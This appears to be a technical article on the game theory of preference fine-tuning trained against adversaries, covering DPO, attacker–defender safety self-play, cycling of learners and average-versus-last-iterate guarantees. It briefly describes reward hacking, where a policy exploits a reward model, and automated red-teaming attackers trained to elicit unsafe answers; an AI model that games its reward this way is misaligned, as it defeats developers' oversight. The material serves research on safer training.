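# Convergence and cycling when preference fine-tuning is trained against an adversary

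## Preference fine-tuning as a game between two learners

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model towards the answers people prefer. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually also training on example answers. In the standard versions, only one model learns at a time. Researchers have also built versions in which the language model trains against a second learner, which may shift weight towards the people the model serves worst, write prompts designed to break it, or change the scores it is trained to raise. Two learners with opposed aims form a game, and game theory has many results on when such a pair converges.

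### Learning from comparisons

Preference fine-tuning uses comparison data. A developer takes a prompt $x$, samples two responses from the model, and asks a person which is better. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

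A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is a network, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that gives each response a number $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Developers fit the scores by minimising

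$$\mathcal{L}_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well. In this setting the model is a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

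The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage, and the weight τ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ.) Developers need the penalty because the reward model learned from responses close to the reference policy and is unreliable elsewhere. A policy that moves too far can score highly with responses nobody would like, which is called reward hacking. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the problem worsens as the policy moves further from the reference.

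This objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula also gives τ a concrete meaning. If one response outscores another by exactly τ, the best policy multiplies its relative odds by $e$, about 2.7. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it sums over every possible response. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets round this. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Only differences of scores matter there, so $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves a loss in the policy alone:

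$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

DPO therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, only comparisons and ordinary gradient descent.

Basic RLHF and DPO both train the policy against a fixed target. In basic RLHF, the reward model is fixed before policy training starts, and in DPO the preference data never change. Training can still fail in many ways, but neither the reward model nor the data change in response to what the policy does.

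### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and regret

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which an opponent reacts to the learner. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. Even wins 1 from Odd if the pennies match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

Suppose Even plays heads with probability $p$ and Odd with probability $q$. Even's expected payoff is

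$$J(p,q) = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If Even must announce $p$ first, Odd can limit Even's expected payoff to $-|2p-1|$ by playing the side less likely to match. Even's best choice is therefore $p=\tfrac12$, which guarantees 0. If Odd must announce first, the same reasoning also gives 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations agree in every zero-sum game with finitely many actions, so $\max_p\min_q J = \min_q\max_p J$. This shared value is the minimax value of the game.

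The pair $p=q=\tfrac12$ is also a Nash equilibrium: neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies it is the only one. To measure how far some other pair is from equilibrium, add up what each player could still gain by switching to the best reply. This total is the duality gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(p,q)=\max_{p'}J(p',q)-\min_{q'}J(p,q') = |2q-1|+|2p-1|,$$

which is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. (Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses half this quantity under the name exploitability.) Say Even plays heads 80% of the time while Odd mixes evenly. Even's payoff is 0, just as at equilibrium, yet the gap is 0.6, because Odd could switch to tails and win 0.6 a round. So a payoff that sits at the right value is poor evidence that the players have reached equilibrium.

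The same measure appears in work on language models. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025), two policies compete over whose responses win more comparisons, and training aims to find a policy with the smallest possible duality gap. The gap is hard to measure because doing so requires finding the best replies, which takes one line of algebra in matching pennies but can require training a new opponent for a language model.

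Regret looks at a whole history of play. It is the payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the payoff the player actually got:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the player's action in round $t$, $b_t$ the opponent's, and $u$ the player's payoff. If Even plays heads ten times while Odd shows four heads and six tails, Even ends on −2. Tails every time would have earned +2, so Even's regret is 4, or 0.4 a round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round falls to zero or below as play goes on. That says nothing about whether the learner's strategy ever stops moving, and two learners can in fact go on circling an equilibrium.

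### Three adversaries for a language model

All three kinds of training against an adversary fit one template:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\pi,v)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $v$ is whatever the adversary controls, and $\ell$ is a loss that the policy minimises and the adversary maximises. In some papers the policy maximises a reward instead, which is the same game with the sign flipped.

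The adversary can be as simple as a list of numbers. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from comparisons that come from several groups of people, such as the inhabitants of different countries. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss and can neglect a small group. Group-robust DPO gives each of the $K$ groups a weight $w_g$, with weights that are never negative and sum to one, and solves

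$$\min_{\pi}\max_{w}\sum_{g=1}^{K}w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$. The best reply to any policy is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the policy that solves the problem is the one whose worst-off group does best. This adversary's half of the duality gap is cheap to compute, which is unusual.

An attacker has far more to choose from. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, let an attacker $\pi_A$ write a prompt $y_A$ and a defender $\pi_D$ answer it with $y_D$. In their idealised game a fixed reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1, with −1 for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one:

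$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big].$$

A single network plays both parts under different instructions. In *MAGIC* (2026) the attacker and the defender are separate models.

The third adversary is the reward model itself, once it stops being fixed. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) the policy trains to raise its expected score, while the reward model trains to widen the gap between its scores for high-quality annotated responses and its scores for the policy's own:

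$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a network that learns to detect fakes. Which side to call the adversary is partly a matter of choice. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) presents repeated rounds of ordinary RLHF as a minimax problem in which the policy, rather than the reward model, is the adversary, because it learns to produce responses that the current reward model overrates. The reward model then trains on new human judgments.

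| Adversary | What it chooses | Its payoff | How often it moves | Model for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on groups, as in Ramesh and colleagues | Each group's share of the training signal | The weighted sum of the groups' losses | Every training step, just before the policy | The policy after the last step |
| An attacker that writes prompts, as in Liu and colleagues | A rewritten version of a seed prompt | Reward for a harmful answer or for the refusal of a harmless request, plus bonuses for correct format and for keeping the seed's intent | Every training step, in the same update as the defender | The shared network, in its role as defender |
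| A reward model that changes against the policy, as in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* | A new scoring rule | The gap between its scores for annotated responses and for the policy's | For one epoch, then the policy trains for one epoch | The language model, without the reward model |

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which an attacker trains alongside several defenders. The company then used the trained attacker to generate training prompts for GPT-5.6, a separate model. A theorem about the defenders would therefore not automatically apply to the model the public uses.

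### Where real training departs from the textbook game

Von Neumann's theorem applies to players who can choose any probabilities over a finite list of actions. A language model can change its probabilities only by changing the parameters of a neural network, and its loss is not convex in those parameters. The loss may have many local minima, and it can rise along a path between two good settings. Ramesh and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium, but only for log-linear policies with a uniform reference policy, which corresponds roughly to training only the last layer of a network on top of fixed features. The proof does not apply when all the layers are trained. Two networks may then reach a point where neither can improve by a small step, although a better reply exists further away.

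Gradients are also noisy, because each step uses only a small sample of prompts and responses, and in the group-weighting algorithm a single comparison. To be fair to small groups, that algorithm multiplies the sampled loss by the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the group. In the paper's survey data, which cover five countries, this factor would be about 8.2 for China (309 entries) and 3.6 for Japan (712 entries). The estimate is right on average but fluctuates from step to step, and this sampling noise can look like a response to the opponent.

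Textbook players also tend to update simultaneously and at the same rate. The reward model in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* instead stays fixed for a whole epoch while the policy trains. The attacker in *MAGIC* gets supervised training first, because an untrained one mostly refused to rewrite harmful requests. Liu and colleagues use one network in both roles, so every update to the attacker also changes the defender. They also shrink the step size η as training proceeds, which would make the later part of a run look more stable whether or not the game was converging.

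Finally, the payoffs often do not sum to zero. How much this matters depends on whether one player can affect the other's extra rewards. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), the attacker earns a bonus for diverse prompts, which the defender cannot influence. Subtracting that bonus from the defender's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing either player's best replies, so the equilibria would stay the same. The same is true of the attacker's bonuses in Liu and colleagues' scheme, but not of the defender's reward for correct format, because the attacker's prompt can affect whether the defender earns it. Liu and colleagues treat all these terms as soft versions of constraints on a zero-sum game, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely large penalties. The rewards that Wallace and colleagues describe as "typically asymmetric" are further from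 zero-sum. Their attacker scores when its attack succeeds, while their defender must both resist the attack and finish its original task. An attack that fails but derails the task leaves both players worse off, which cannot happen in matching pennies.

The theory is still useful, but a theorem about a game and a claim about a trained model need separate checking. Murphy warns that self-play, in which a model trains against itself, can oscillate outside the best-behaved class of games. Liu and colleagues prove that their defender is safe at equilibrium, but say the theorem does not guarantee that training gets there. Ramesh and colleagues prove convergence under assumptions that include a convex loss, but their proof covers the average iterate (the average of the parameters from every step of training), while their algorithm returns the last iterate (the parameters after the final update).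 Developers also generally ship a single checkpoint. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented model from an ordinary RLHF run, is the checkpoint from iteration 29. For each of the three games, we therefore need to check whether training settles and whether the theory covers the last model.

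## Why two learners can circle instead of settling

Whether two opposed learners settle can depend on a detail as small as which one updates first. A game in which each player controls a single number shows this, and simple algebra gives its exact behaviour.

### One number per player

One player chooses a number $x$ and the other chooses $y$. The first player's payoff is $\sigma xy$ and the second's is $-\sigma xy$, where the constant $\sigma>0$ measures how strongly each choice affects the other player's incentives. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$, because a player whose opponent chooses any other number can gain without limit. Matching pennies has the same form with $\sigma=4$, since Even's payoff is $4xy$ when $x=p-\tfrac12$ and $y=q-\tfrac12$, except that the probabilities $p$ and $q$ must stay between 0 and 1.

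Suppose both players learn by gradient steps of size η. The first player's payoff rises with $x$ at rate $\sigma y$, so the first player adds $\eta\sigma y$ to $x$. The second player, who wants the payment to fall, subtracts $\eta\sigma x$ from $y$. If both work from the current position and move at the same moment, the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{t+1}\\y_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&\eta\sigma\\-\eta\sigma&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\y_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

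The eigenvalues of this matrix are $1\pm i\eta\sigma$. Their imaginary parts make the pair rotate around the equilibrium. Their magnitude, $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\sigma^2}$, is the factor by which the distance from equilibrium grows at every step. With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% a step, and a full turn takes about 63 steps. This growth compounds, so the distance is about 1.6 times its initial value after 100 steps and about 145 times after 1,000.

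The players always move at right angles to the line that joins them to the equilibrium, so each step follows a tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and ends outside that circle. A smaller step reduces this outward movement but doesn't remove it. At η = 0.01, the players need about 10,000 steps to make as many turns as they made in 1,000 steps before, and they still end up 1.6 times as far from equilibrium as they started. Shrinking the step during training can stop the growth, but no schedule of steps brings the players closer, because each step multiplies their distance from equilibrium by a factor that is never below 1. If the steps shrink fast enough, for example by half each time, the players come to rest away from equilibrium. If the step in round $t$ is $1/t$, their distance levels off but they keep circling, ever more slowly.

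Now let the players take turns, so that the second player sees the new $x$ before moving:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\sigma y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\sigma x_{t+1}.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\eta\sigma\\-\eta\sigma&1-\eta^2\sigma^2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is exactly 1. A patch of starting points may therefore change shape, but its area stays the same, whereas simultaneous steps enlarge it by a factor of $1+\eta^2\sigma^2$ each time. Constant area alone would still allow the patch to stretch out to infinity in one direction. What prevents this is that the quantity $x^2+y^2+\eta\sigma xy$ never changes, and for $\eta\sigma<2$ the points that share one value of it form an ellipse around the equilibrium. The players can neither escape from their ellipse nor spiral inwards.

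In the following runs both versions start from $x=1$, $y=0$, with σ = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Step | Simultaneous: $x$, $y$ | Distance from equilibrium | Taking turns: $x$, $y$ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000, 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000, 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.000, −0.100 | 1.005 | 1.000, −0.100 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.990, −0.200 | 1.010 | 0.990, −0.199 | 1.010 |
| 10 | 0.571, −0.883 | 1.051 | 0.582, −0.843 | 1.024 |
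| 100 | −1.409, 0.849 | 1.645 | −0.864, 0.548 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 94.2, 109.9 | 144.8 | 0.859, 0.471 | 0.980 |

The two versions look almost the same for the first few steps. When the players take turns, their distance from equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026 for as long as they play.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved the general version, in which each player chooses a list of numbers and a matrix $A$ replaces σ. They state the step-size limit as $\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}\le 2/\|A\|$. The inequality should be strict, because in the one-number game most orbits grow without bound when ησ is exactly 2.

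As the step size goes to zero, both versions approach the same continuous motion, $\dot x=\sigma y$ and $\dot y=-\sigma x$. This motion keeps $x^2+y^2$ constant, so the players go round a circle forever. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, point out that these are the equations of a mass on a spring, with one player's strategy as the position, the other's as the momentum, and distance from equilibrium as the energy. Taking turns corresponds to a standard method for simulating springs and planets, which physicists use because it keeps the energy nearly constant over long runs. The average position over a full circle is the equilibrium, so guarantees about averages can hold in games where the players are never close to equilibrium.

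The training schemes differ in update order. Group-robust DPO updates the group weights first and then the policy, while Liu and colleagues train the attacker and defender in the same update.

### Learning rules for probabilities

A policy consists of probabilities, and a plain gradient step can push a probability below zero. The multiplicative weights update avoids this by multiplying. If action $i$ would have earned $u_i$ against the opponent's current strategy, its new probability is

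$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{x_i\,e^{\eta u_i}}{\sum_k x_k\,e^{\eta u_k}}.$$

For example, suppose Even plays heads half the time and Odd plays heads 80% of the time. Heads then earns Even 0.6 on average and tails −0.6. With η = 0.1, Even's probability of heads rises from 50% to about 53%.

After many rounds from an even start, each probability is proportional to $e^{\eta s_i}$, where the score $s_i$ is the total that action $i$ would have earned so far. Multiplicative weights is thus one case of a broader family called follow-the-regularized-leader, in which the player chooses

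$$x=\arg\max_{x}\Big\{\langle s,x\rangle-\tfrac1\eta h(x)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the total payoff that the mix $x$ would have earned in the past. The regularizer $h$ is a convex penalty that keeps the player from putting all the probability on the action that has done best so far. Choosing $h(x)=\sum_i x_i\log x_i$ gives multiplicative weights. Choosing $h(x)=\tfrac12\sum_i x_i^2$ gives a form of gradient ascent that replaces any invalid result with the nearest valid set of probabilities.

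This resembles the solution of the RLHF objective, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\tau}$, with accumulated scores in place of the reward and $1/\eta$ in place of $\tau$. But the scores keep accumulating while the regularizer stays the same size, so its pull towards the starting strategy fades as play goes on. A KL penalty applied in every round keeps its strength and can damp the circling.

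### Recurrence in continuous time

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that the circling in the smallest game has a counterpart across this whole family. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, in which both players follow the regularized leader in continuous time. The game must have an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action a positive probability. The players may use different regularizers, but both must be continuous, strictly convex and suitably smooth. Under these conditions almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning that the strategies return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence unless the strategies started at rest.

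The proof rests on Poincaré's own theorem, which needs two facts about a system: its motion preserves volume, and its orbits stay bounded.

Volume preservation is the easier part to show. Mertikopoulos and colleagues track the differences between the scores of a player's actions instead of the probabilities of playing them. The rate at which these differences change depends on the opponent's play and not directly on the player's own scores. The flow therefore has zero divergence, which means that a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves.

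For boundedness they use a quantity that plays the part of energy,

$$G=\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[h_i^*(s_i)-\langle s_i,x_i^*\rangle\Big],\qquad h_i^*(s)=\max_x\big\{\langle s,x\rangle-h_i(x)\big\},$$

where $s_i$ is now player $i$'s list of scores and $x_i^*$ is that player's equilibrium strategy. Because the game is zero-sum, the two players' contributions to the change in $G$ cancel, and $G$ stays constant. Under multiplicative weights, $G$ is, up to a constant, the sum of the KL divergences of the players' current strategies from equilibrium. In matching pennies this means that the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ never changes. If Even starts at 80% heads and Odd at 50%, Even's probability will swing between 80% and 20% for ever, and so will Odd's.

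This last part depends on the equilibrium being interior, meaning that it uses every action. In that case no score difference can grow without limit, because $G$ would grow with it and $G$ is constant. If the equilibrium leaves some action out, that action's score can fall behind forever without driving $G$ to infinity. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the players then gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep circling among the others. If the game has only one equilibrium and it involves no mixing, each player is left with a single action, so the players converge. Safety training would be such a game if a single response were best against everything an attacker could write.

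Recurrence is weaker than moving in a closed loop. When each player has two actions, the players retrace the same loop, but with many actions the path can wander widely between returns, and the theorem puts no limit on how long a return takes. A language model chooses among an enormous number of responses, so even if the theorem applied to it exactly, a training run could easily end before the first return.

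The payoffs don't have to sum exactly to zero. The result still holds if one player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount, so an attacker's reward can be three times the defender's loss. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends the result to harmonic games, a much wider class of conflicts that includes zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) lets the payoffs change over time. Recurrence still occurs if the changes repeat with a fixed period and leave the equilibrium where it was, although the average strategy may then not converge to the equilibrium.

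### Constant steps push the players to the edge

Real learners take steps of finite size, which makes multiplicative weights move away from equilibrium, as simultaneous gradient steps do. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in a game with an interior equilibrium, the KL divergence from equilibrium never falls. Players who start away from equilibrium drift outwards to the boundary, the set of strategies that give some action zero probability. This happens even if the two players use different step sizes or decrease them slowly.

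Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, found a short proof independently. It tracks an energy $H$, which is $G$ with each player's part divided by that player's step size $\eta_i$. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and steps of at most ¼,

$$H_{t+1}-H_t\;\ge\;\frac14\sum_i\frac{V_i}{\eta_i},$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of $e^{\eta_i u}$ across player $i$'s actions, weighted by their current probabilities. The variance is zero only when all the actions in use earn the same. Away from both the equilibrium and the boundary it stays above some positive level, so $H$ rises at every step by at least a fixed amount. $H$ would then grow past any limit, which is impossible in the interior, so the players must approach the edge.

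We can work out the drift near equilibrium by hand if we write each strategy in matching pennies as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In each round Even adds $2\eta(2q-1)$ to its log-odds, which is almost exactly η times Odd's log-odds when $q$ is near one half. Odd subtracts the corresponding amount, $2\eta(2p-1)$, from its own. This is the one-number game with σ = 1, so with η = 0.1 the swings again grow about 1.6-fold every 100 steps. If Even starts at 51% heads and Odd at 50%, the swings reach about 57% after 400 steps.

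Cheung shows that in a two-player game whose only equilibrium gives every action positive probability, with small enough steps, at least two of the players' action probabilities keep falling below any threshold you name and then recovering above a fixed level. In a snapshot taken while those probabilities are low, a strategy would seem to have collapsed onto a few actions.

Gradient learners with a fixed step behave similarly. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) shows that when each player has two actions and the equilibrium is interior, after some finite time at least one player is always playing a single action with certainty. The scores continue to spiral outwards. Each turn of the spiral adds a roughly constant amount to the energy, and the length of a turn is proportional to the energy, so turns take longer and longer. After $T$ steps the players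 have completed only about $\sqrt T$ turns, up to a constant factor. During such a run, play looks steady for longer and longer stretches, each ending in a switch.

The outward spiral also makes the outcome hard to predict. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) prove that multiplicative weights with a constant step is chaotic in the space of scores, meaning that tiny differences in the starting scores grow exponentially. Two runs that start almost identically can therefore be at quite different points in their cycles when training stops.

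### Taking turns with probabilities

Taking turns removed the outward drift in the one-number game, and similar structure appears in games over probabilities. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) studies a family of updates that includes multiplicative weights, and shows that taking turns simulates the continuous motion in score space in a way that roughly preserves its energy. Katona, Wang and Wibisono (2024), in *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent*, analyse the slightly altered energy that these updates conserve. In *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026), a modified multiplicative weights keeps a version of regret adapted to turn-taking below $8\log d$ for $d$ actions, however long the game lasts. All three papers use these facts to prove guarantees about the average strategy, but those guarantees allow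 the last strategy to keep moving.

*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on rock-paper-scissors. The players took turns making gradient steps, and any step that left the set of valid probabilities was moved back into it. At first the orbit ran into the boundary of this set and lost energy at each collision. Once the orbit was small enough to fit inside, it stopped losing energy, and the players kept cycling without touching the boundary again.

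Nan and colleagues' theorem for such games requires a step size η no larger than the smallest equilibrium probability divided by $\|A\|$. For rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, this allows η up to about 0.19. With a million actions, the smallest probability is at most one in a million and the permitted step shrinks accordingly, so the theorem would be of little use for choosing a language model's step size.

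For one learning rule, the order of updates can decide whether players converge. Regret matching, a method behind several strong poker programs, plays each action in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used it. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant that counts the most recent round's regret one and a half times, as a guess about the next round. The paper constructs a matrix game in which players who take turns converge to a single equilibrium. If they update simultaneously from the same starting point, the duality gap stays above a positive level in the long run. Taking turns is not enough by itself, since plain gradient players who take turns still cycle. The players in this game converge because their rule also includes a prediction.

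### Noise, curvature and neural networks

The recurrence theorem assumes exact payoffs, but preference fine-tuning estimates its gradients from small samples. In the one-number game, suppose each gradient carries independent random error with mean zero and variance $v$. When the players take turns, the quantity $x^2+y^2+\eta\sigma xy$ then rises by $2\eta^2v$ per step on average instead of staying constant. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $v=1$, players who start at distance 1 are typically at a distance of about 4.6 after 1,000 steps. That is far less than 145, but the orbit is no longer closed.

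*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) proves that in harmonic games any amount of noise makes the average energy of follow-the-regularized-leader grow to infinity, and the strategies drift towards the boundary. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) considers players who see only the results of randomly drawn actions. Once their strategies leave a region in the interior, the expected time until they return is infinite, provided the game has an interior equilibrium with rational probabilities. A noisy run may therefore never show the regular returns that "cycling" suggests, even when the underlying game has no tendency to settle.

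Curvature works in the opposite direction. All the games so far are linear in each player's own strategy, so nothing pulls a player back towards the middle. Give each player in the one-number game a cost of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times the square of that player's own number, and the growth factor for simultaneous steps becomes

$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\mu)^2+\eta^2\sigma^2}.$$

With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, this drops below 1 when μ exceeds about 0.05, and the players spiral inwards. Little curvature is needed because the outward drift is small. If there is also noise, the players do not settle exactly. For strongly monotone games, in which every player's payoff has enough curvature of this kind, *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) finds that noise still pushes the players outwards and the pull of the game only partly counters it.

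Neural networks break the recurrence proof at its first step. In score space, a player's speed depends only on the opponent. A network's gradient depends on its own parameters as well, and one update changes the probabilities of many responses together, so nothing guarantees that volume is preserved. But cycling can outlive the proof. Suppose both players in matching pennies hold their log-odds as a trainable parameter and follow the ordinary gradient of their payoff in continuous time. Even's parameter then moves at speed $2p(1-p)(2q-1)$, which depends on Even's own $p$, and the flow no longer preserves volume in these parameters. Yet a short calculation shows that

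$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}+\frac{1}{q(1-q)}$$

stays constant, so the players still go round in closed loops. For two large networks nobody has a comparable formula, and whether they cycle has to be settled by measurement.

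## What a guarantee about the average says about the final model

Two learners can circle an equilibrium forever while the average of their strategies over time approaches it. Many convergence theorems for opposed learners concern this average because low regret is enough to make it converge.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose the first player chooses $x_t$ in round $t$ and the second chooses $y_t$, and the first receives $J(x_t,y_t)$ from the second. After $T$ rounds their regrets are

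$$R_1=\max_x\sum_t J(x,y_t)-\sum_t J(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_2=\sum_t J(x_t,y_t)-\min_y\sum_t J(x_t,y).$$

When we add the two, the payoffs from actual play cancel. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so a sum over rounds equals $T$ times the payoff against the opponent's average strategy. With $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the two averages,

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}=\max_x J(x,\bar y)-\min_y J(\bar x,y)=\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

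The duality gap of the averages is therefore exactly the sum of the regrets divided by $T$. If $J$ is merely concave in $x$ and convex in $y$, the gap is at most that number. The result doesn't depend on how the players chose their moves, so it holds whether they update simultaneously or take turns.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used an argument of this kind to prove von Neumann's theorem, and their *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) is the usual reference for it. In the 1996 version, a learner with $n$ actions and losses between 0 and 1 uses multiplicative weights against an opponent who makes the best reply every round. Each player's average strategy then comes within

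$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}+\frac{\ln n}{T}$$

of the value of the game. After 10,000 rounds this is about 0.038 for a thousand actions and 0.054 for a million. A huge number of possible responses is thus much less of an obstacle for the average than it was for the step-size limit in rock-paper-scissors.

A guarantee about the average can mean little for any single strategy, as matching pennies shows. In the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, let Even start at 80% heads and Odd at 50%. The pair then passes through (50%, 20%), (20%, 50%) and (50%, 80%) before returning to the start. The loop is symmetric, so each player's average over a full turn is 50%, and the gap for the averages is zero. The gap for the current strategies never falls below 0.6 and rises to about 0.89. Even reaches 50% twice a turn and cannot be exploited at those moments, but that is when Odd is most exploitable.

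Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove the same identity for networks of many players and warn that it does not extend to the last iterate. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) studies players who see only the actions their opponents actually took. Its analysis suggests that, under some technical conditions, requiring the best possible regret can itself make the last iterate oscillate, whatever the algorithm.

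A guarantee for the last iterate can also take much longer to reach. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that, if players see only the payoff of the actions they took, the average's gap can shrink like $t^{-1/2}$, but the last iterate's expected gap cannot shrink faster than $t^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 then takes ten thousand rounds for the average and at least a million for the last iterate. Hait and colleagues remove this difference for players who also see each other's actions, as is usual in preference learning.

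### Four ways to average a language model

Developers can average a language model's strategies in several ways because each strategy is a function of billions of weights, whereas in matching pennies a strategy is a probability and there is only one obvious way to average it.

| What the developer combines | Model that answers | Stored models; runs per response | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
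| Saved checkpoints, with a fresh random draw for each prompt | $\pi_t$ with random $t$ | $T$; 1 | Yes |
| Probabilities of whole responses | $\frac1T\sum_t\pi_t(y\mid x)$ | $T$; $T$ | Yes |
| Weights, counted equally | $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ with $\bar\theta=\frac1T\sum_t\theta_t$ | 1; 1 | If the loss is convex in the weights |
| Weights, with recent ones counting more | $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{ema}}}$, where $\theta_{\mathrm{ema}}\leftarrow\rho\,\theta_{\mathrm{ema}}+(1-\rho)\,\theta_t$ | 1; 1 | No |

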